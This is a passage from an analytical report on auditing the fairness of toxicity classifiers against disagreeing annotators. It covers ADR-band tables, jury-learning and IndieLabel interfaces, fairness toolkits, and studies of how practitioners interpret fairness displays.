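The table adds some of the information missing from the heatmap of models A and B. It assumes that 50 people made 1,000 annotations, and that the average ADRs in the three bands are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.45. The numbers in brackets are each model's distance from the majority vote.

| ADR band | Annotators | Annotations | Majority vote | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
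| Low | 30 | 600 | 0.90 | 0.80 (−0.10) | 0.75 (−0.15) |
| Medium | 15 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.65 (−0.10) | 0.70 (−0.05) |
| High | 5 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.45 (−0.10) | 0.60 (+0.05) |

A line or column for the majority vote helps explain each model's inequality. Model A is exactly ten points below the majority vote in every band, so it is less accurate but no more unequal. Model B is further below the majority vote than Model A in the low band, but above it in the high band.

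The majority vote has a small advantage as a reference because it includes the vote of the annotator it is compared with. Alipour and colleagues avoided this by comparing each annotator with the majority vote of the others. By that standard, the language models they tested agreed with the majority about as well as the average annotator did. An auditor could add this human benchmark as a second line.

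Every row should show its group size and an interval. The high band contains only five people, so if their individual accuracies typically vary by ten points, the 95% interval for model A runs from roughly 0.32 to 0.58. An auditor comparing the models should also give an interval for the difference between them. Balayn and Bozzon likewise recommend publishing each group's score, size and composition along with the summary measure.

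Charts should also split the results by class. Suppose 20 of the 100 annotations in the high band are "toxic", and the models have these rates:

| High band only | True positive rate | True negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

B's 15-point lead disappears if both classes count equally, since the two rates average 0.525 for each model. B is more accurate because it flags fewer comments and most of the annotations are "not toxic". Dissenters who want protection from abuse would be better off with A, while those who object to excessive moderation would prefer B.

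Each colour should represent the same value in every heatmap. If software scales the colours to each model's own range, A's 0.45 and B's 0.60 both get the darkest shade. The two columns then look almost identical, although the gap between the low and high bands is 35 points for A and 15 for B.

The band edges should stay fixed too. ADR does not depend on the model, so with fixed edges and the same test data, each row contains the same people for every model. Merging the medium and high bands would shrink A's gap from 35 points to 20 without any change in the model's outputs. If a band is too small to report, the auditor should merge it for all the models and say so.

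Bands that each hold a fixed share of people, such as the quarter that Mokhberian and colleagues used, avoid tiny groups, but their edges differ between datasets. The top quarter may start at an ADR of 0.15 in one dataset and 0.35 in another, so charts of the two should show the edges beside the rows.

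## Interactive tools, and how people read fairness displays

A static chart shows only the groups, bands and measures that its designer chose. Interactive tools let readers make some of these choices themselves. Readers can check how a decision would change with different annotators, or where a classifier's outputs differ from their own opinions.

### Composing a jury

Gordon and colleagues' interface for jury learning, which predicts the ratings of a chosen panel of annotators, starts with twelve empty seats. The user describes who should fill each one. A description can use a single trait, such as being Black, or a combination, such as being a Black LGBTQ+ woman, but only if the dataset records those traits. The interface blocks any group with too few annotators for repeated draws. This stops users from basing a decision on two or three people, but it also excludes the groups least represented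 among the annotators.

The user then enters a comment, and the interface displays the median verdict beside a histogram of the verdicts of all 100 sampled juries. If 85 juries call the comment toxic and 15 do not, the user can see that the outcome depends somewhat on which members of each group the system drew. The histogram does not show errors in the model's predictions of jurors' ratings. If the model predicts ratings that are too lenient for everyone, all 100 juries can agree on the wrong verdict.

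To measure such errors, the researchers used 550 cases in which a panel of ten people had rated the same comment. The predicted average for each panel differed from the real average by 0.27 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The difference was 0.41 for a conventional model, whose input did not include who was on the panel.

When a user selects a jury, the interface breaks down its votes by seat or by demographic trait. Selecting a juror shows that person's predicted rating, background and past annotations, and the model's usual error for them. The interface also marks where the juror's rating falls within the spread of predicted ratings for the whole group. Suppose a Black juror's predicted rating is 3, while most Black annotators' predicted ratings are close to 1. The display makes it obvious that this juror is unusual, so a user is less likely to mistake one rating for the opinion of Black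 people in general. However, predicted ratings usually vary less than real ones, so the display probably understates how much members of a group disagree.

The interface can also find a "counterfactual jury", the smallest change to the panel that would reverse the verdict. In the earlier example of a jury drawn from groups A and B, the comment counted as toxic if B had at least four of the twelve seats. If B had two seats, giving it two more would reverse the verdict.

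With many groups, the system has to search for the answer. If group *k* has *p*<sub>k</sub> seats now and *p*<sub>k</sub>\* seats on the new jury, the system minimises

Σ (*p*<sub>k</sub> − *p*<sub>k</sub>\*)²,

while keeping twelve seats in total and requiring an average on the other side of the threshold. Because the formula squares the differences, the smallest change is not always the one that replaces the fewest people. Replacing two members of one group with two of another costs 2² + 2² = 8. Replacing three jurors from three different groups with jurors from three further groups costs only 6. If both changes reverse the verdict, the system will present the second as the smaller.

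The search also treats the predictions as exact. In the example with groups A and B, the two extra seats raise the average rating by only 0.25, which is less than the model's typical error for a panel of ten, so real jurors might not reverse the decision. A reversal after two seats shows that the verdict depends on the panel, but it doesn't show which panel is right. A platform that already wants a comment removed could use the same search to find a jury that would remove it. Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish their juries and let the public try out others.

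Users can vary the panel by comment. For example, they can write a rule that fixes six seats and gives the other six to women when a comment contains "#metoo", or to Black jurors when it contains "#blm".

In the study, 18 moderators filled in a simplified form that offered only gender, race and political affiliation, then explained their choices in a survey, so the study did not test most of these features. Of the 16 whose juries the researchers analysed, 13 cited diversity, equal representation or fairness, and 10 gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. Six expected their jury to call more comments toxic. It remains unknown whether moderators would understand the histogram, the spread within a group or the counterfactual jury.

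### Auditing a classifier against one user's opinions

*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar model for a different purpose. Its tool, IndieLabel, lets people without technical training check Perspective API against their own idea of toxicity. Users may have encountered problems that expert auditors don't think to test.

Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the procedure. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range of toxicity, with extra ones near the border between toxic and non-toxic. In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a model that predicts how the user would rate a much larger set of comments. So few ratings are enough because the tool also uses the classifier's disaggregated training data, which show how other people rated the same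 comments.

The user then picks a topic from a menu or defines one with a list of words. A histogram shows where Perspective API's scores match the user's predicted ratings and where they differ. The user reads some of the comments, selects examples and writes notes for a report to the developers. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

The comparison treats the user as the standard and the classifier as the thing to be judged, which suits a task without correct labels. But the standard consists mostly of predictions, and that can create many false alarms. Suppose a user would really disagree with the classifier on 15% of comments, and the tool mispredicts the user's label on 15%, independently of whether the two disagree. Two kinds of comment then appear as disagreements:

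- real disagreements that the tool predicts correctly: 0.15 × 0.85 = 12.75%
- agreements that the tool mispredicts: 0.85 × 0.15 = 12.75%

Half of the disagreements on the screen would be false. Users can remove these by reading each comment before reporting it, as the tool encourages. They are less likely to find real disagreements that the tool displays as agreement. The histogram remains unreliable because nobody reads every comment it counts.

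In a test by Lam and colleagues, 17 non-technical participants identified problems that expert audits had already reported, along with some less familiar ones. They found, for example, that Perspective API missed veiled hate and flagged slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed. According to Stanford HAI, some participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed in every case. A developer who received both reports would still have to choose between them, and 17 participants are too few to show which view is more common among users.

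*Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, by Lam, Pan and colleagues, announced a public version of IndieLabel that sends users' reports to a database of AI vulnerabilities. The tool was built around Perspective API, which closes at the end of 2026. After that, users will have to connect a different classifier if they want to audit a working one.

Newer tools for user audits focus on generative AI. *WeAudit* (2025) helps users and developers examine image generators together, and 45 users tried it over three weeks. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collects a community's everyday exchanges with language models, along with what people wanted and whether they thought they got it. Both give users' judgements more weight, but neither compares a classifier with the annotators whose labels it learned from.

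### General fairness tools

Jury learning and IndieLabel need disaggregated labels. General fairness tools work with a much wider range of classifiers, but most are designed for datasets in which every item already has one correct label.

| Tool | Main use | Labels it expects | Latest sign of maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What-If Tool | Editing examples and comparing groups without writing code | One per item | Release in October 2021; code change in September 2024 |
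| Fairness Indicators | Computing common fairness measures on large datasets | One per item | Version 0.47.0 by March 2025; its underlying library changed in June 2026 |
| FairVis | Finding and comparing subgroups with combined traits | One per item | Research prototype from 2019 |
| AI Fairness 360 | Measuring and reducing unfairness | One per item | Release in April 2024; code change in December 2024 |
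| Fairlearn | Measuring and reducing unfairness | One per item | Version 0.13.0 by October 2025 |
| Boxer | Comparing classifiers on chosen subsets of data | One per item | Research prototype |
| TensorBoard plug-in for large label spaces | Finding labels that occur unusually often with a trait | Thousands of different labels, many of them missing | Published in 2022 |

Google launched the What-If Tool to let people probe a model without writing custom code, as Google Research's *The What-If Tool* explains. The tool has had no new release for five years, according to RepositoryStats and Ecosyste.ms, which track software projects. Fairlearn and Fairness Indicators show more recent activity. Fairlearn's documentation lists version 0.13.0, and Ecosyste.ms records work in 2026 on the library Fairness Indicators is built on.

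Such neglect is common. Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, examined 61 fairness tools and classified 32.2% as active, 62.7% as inactive and 5.1% as archived. They used a statistical model trained on other software projects, so some classifications may be wrong. Projects from companies and other non-academic organisations were the most stable, which suggests that research prototypes like FairVis and Boxer are less likely to be maintained.

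None of the seven tools has a built-in place for annotators' identities. An auditor can get around this by giving each annotation its own row. A comment with ten annotations then appears ten times, with the same classifier output but a different annotator's label and gender in each row. Fairlearn can then compute accuracy separately for male and female annotators, which amounts to individual scoring.

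With this workaround, Fairlearn's confidence intervals are too narrow when annotators and comments repeat, because Fairlearn computes them by resampling rows. Annotators who labelled more comments also count for more, unless the auditor adds weights.

The TensorBoard plug-in comes closest to avoiding the need for a correct label. Bäuerle, Turker and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Identification of Problematic Bias in Large Label Spaces*, designed it for image collections with thousands of possible labels, where nobody can check every label on every image. It uses normalised pointwise mutual information, which measures how often a label *x* and a trait *y* occur together compared with chance:

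ln[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))] / −ln *p*(*x*, *y*).

The result is 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they always do and −1 if they never do. An image's labels describe different things in it, such as a wheel and a door, not different people's opinions. But an auditor could treat each annotation as a separate item and the annotator's gender as the trait. If women and men supply equal numbers of annotations, and women call 30% toxic while men call 20% toxic, the score for "toxic" is about 0.10 for women and −0.10 for men. These scores show that women are stricter, but not whether the classifier follows men's or women's judgements.

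Balayn and colleagues announced plans in 2019 to add their measure of opinion exclusion to AI Fairness 360, IBM's toolkit. There is no sign that they did. The *aif360* page on piwheels, a package index, lists six full releases since the start of 2020. In May 2026, PyPI, the main index for Python software, still listed the last of these, from April 2024, as the newest. The notes for one major release, reproduced by the security service Safety, name two new measures, differential fairness and rich subgroup fairness. Both compare groups and subgroups, not annotators who disagree with the majority.

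An auditor can approximate the published scores without the integration by adding each annotator's ADR band as a column and using a general tool to compute accuracy by band. To reproduce the scores exactly, the auditor would have to average within each annotator first, because the tools average over rows.

### Displays of disagreement in annotation software

Software for collecting labels records annotators' identities, and some of it charts disagreement. HumanSignal, which makes the annotation platform Label Studio, documents a dashboard that compares how often each label appears in people's annotations and in a model's predictions. John Snow Labs' *Analytics Dashboard* includes charts of agreement and tables of what each annotator marked in a text.

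These displays mainly help managers improve the labels. John Snow Labs presents its tables as a way to find inconsistencies and align annotators with the guidelines. HumanSignal warns that low agreement can result from ambiguous data or overlapping labels, not just poor work. Its comparison of label counts would miss an unfair classifier. If the annotators and the model both label 20% of comments toxic, the bars match, even if the model's choice of comments reflects only one group's judgements.

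*From disagreement to data* presents a University of Stuttgart tool in which two annotators label the same text separately, then discuss their differences in a chat and may revise their labels. Experts settle the cases that remain. The tool saves the discussions and every change to the guidelines, so an auditor could see which rule two people read differently. However, the process aims for a single final label, and an annotator may give way in the chat without changing their mind. The first, separate labels are therefore the ones to keep for an audit of opinions.

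People who will build classifiers may have little practice reading fairness displays. According to *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026), machine learning courses typically use datasets with ready-made labels, so students often never learn how annotators disagreed.

### How practitioners choose between toxicity classifiers

An accurate display can still lead people to a poor decision. In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) asked 24 machine learning practitioners to choose one of three versions of BERT as the toxicity classifier for a new social media platform. One was a standard model, one was trained to avoid changing its output when a comment mentioned a different identity ("individual fairness"), and one was trained for similar accuracy on comments about different groups ("group fairness").

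Participants saw four views in the same order and chose a model after each. The first showed overall accuracy. The second showed accuracy on comments containing words for certain minorities. The third showed four sentences in which the identity changed, such as "a sad day for [lesbian, white, American] people everywhere". In the fourth, participants ran ten tests and could use their own words. The table shows how the models performed and how many of the 24 participants chose each one.

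| | Standard model | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 89.6% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Comments with the same output after a change of identity | 49.7% | 73.6% | 72.3% |
| Average gap in balanced accuracy for minority groups | 6.0 points | 4.5 points | 4.6 points |
| Chosen after overall accuracy | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Chosen after accuracy by group | 10 | 2 | 12 |
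| Chosen after the four sentences | 7 | 16 | 1 |
| Chosen after their own tests | 9 | 11 | 4 |

Ashktorab and colleagues conclude that the view strongly influences the choice. The two fairer models are almost identical on all three measures, yet support for the group-fairness model fell from 12 people to one when the view changed, and support for the other rose from two to 16. The group view displayed only a few minority groups, and the sentence view only four sentences, so small differences on those groups or sentences could outweigh the models' near-equality on the full dataset. Since everyone saw the views in the same order, the experiment can't separate the effect of each view from the effect of what participants had already seen.

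Some participants also read the group view in a way its designers had not intended. On comments containing words such as "black" and "African American", the standard model caught 94.2% of the toxic comments but also flagged 40.5% of the harmless ones. All ten participants who chose this model cited its success at catching toxic comments about minorities. The display used a green triangle where a model did better on a group than overall and a red one where it did worse. Group fairness requires the differences to be small in both directions, so a large green triangle indicated a fairness problem even though its colour suggested a good result. Colouring the triangles by the size of the gap would remove this misleading cue.

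The study did not show participants any disagreement among annotators, although the data came from a Jigsaw project in which many people judged each comment. Participants still disagreed with each other, because the four sentences had no labels and they supplied their own. One chose the individual-fairness model because none of the sentences seemed toxic. Another found most of them "a little toxic" and preferred the standard model, which flagged more. Each judged the models by their own standard, and a chart of how annotators had voted would at least have shown them that others saw the sentences differently.

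Letting people design their own tests did not solve the problem. In 56% of the 97 tests where participants altered the sentence or identity, they kept a sentence the researchers had supplied and changed only the identity. The sentences they wrote themselves were mostly either obviously hateful or obviously harmless. Of the 62 groups they defined, 81% combined different identities from one category, such as several religions, which can hide a gap that affects only one of them. Participants rated the ready-made tests more useful than their own, and several said they struggled to think of examples.

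This is a reason to have the tool choose the comments when labels are disputed. Users who test only clear cases will never see a classifier's output match one group's labels and contradict another's. IndieLabel's extra comments near the border of toxicity are better suited to showing this. An auditor with disaggregated labels could go further and select the comments on which groups of annotators disagree most.

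### Text, charts and trust

Two larger studies recruited people online to test how presentation affects their views of fairness. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (2021), van Berkel and colleagues showed 80 people predictive models' outputs as text or as a scatterplot, and the format significantly changed how fair people thought the models were. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023), Gaba and colleagues ran a series of experiments with more than 1,500 people, who gave fairness more weight when they read about it in text than when they saw it in a bar chart. Telling participants explicitly that a model was biased also affected them more than showing them its past biased performance.

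Neither experiment was about annotators who disagree over the right label, so the effects may differ in size for subjective labels. Even so, auditors should probably test a display on its intended readers and not rely on a chart alone to convey a gap.

The wording matters as much as the format. "The classifier is wrong about women's comments more often" implies that the comments have correct labels and that women wrote them, when the groups being compared are the annotators. A display can instead give the share of each group's annotations that the classifier matches, which describes the gap without implying that any group is right. This wording is also less alarming than saying the classifier is biased, and nobody seems to have tested whether readers would take it as seriously.
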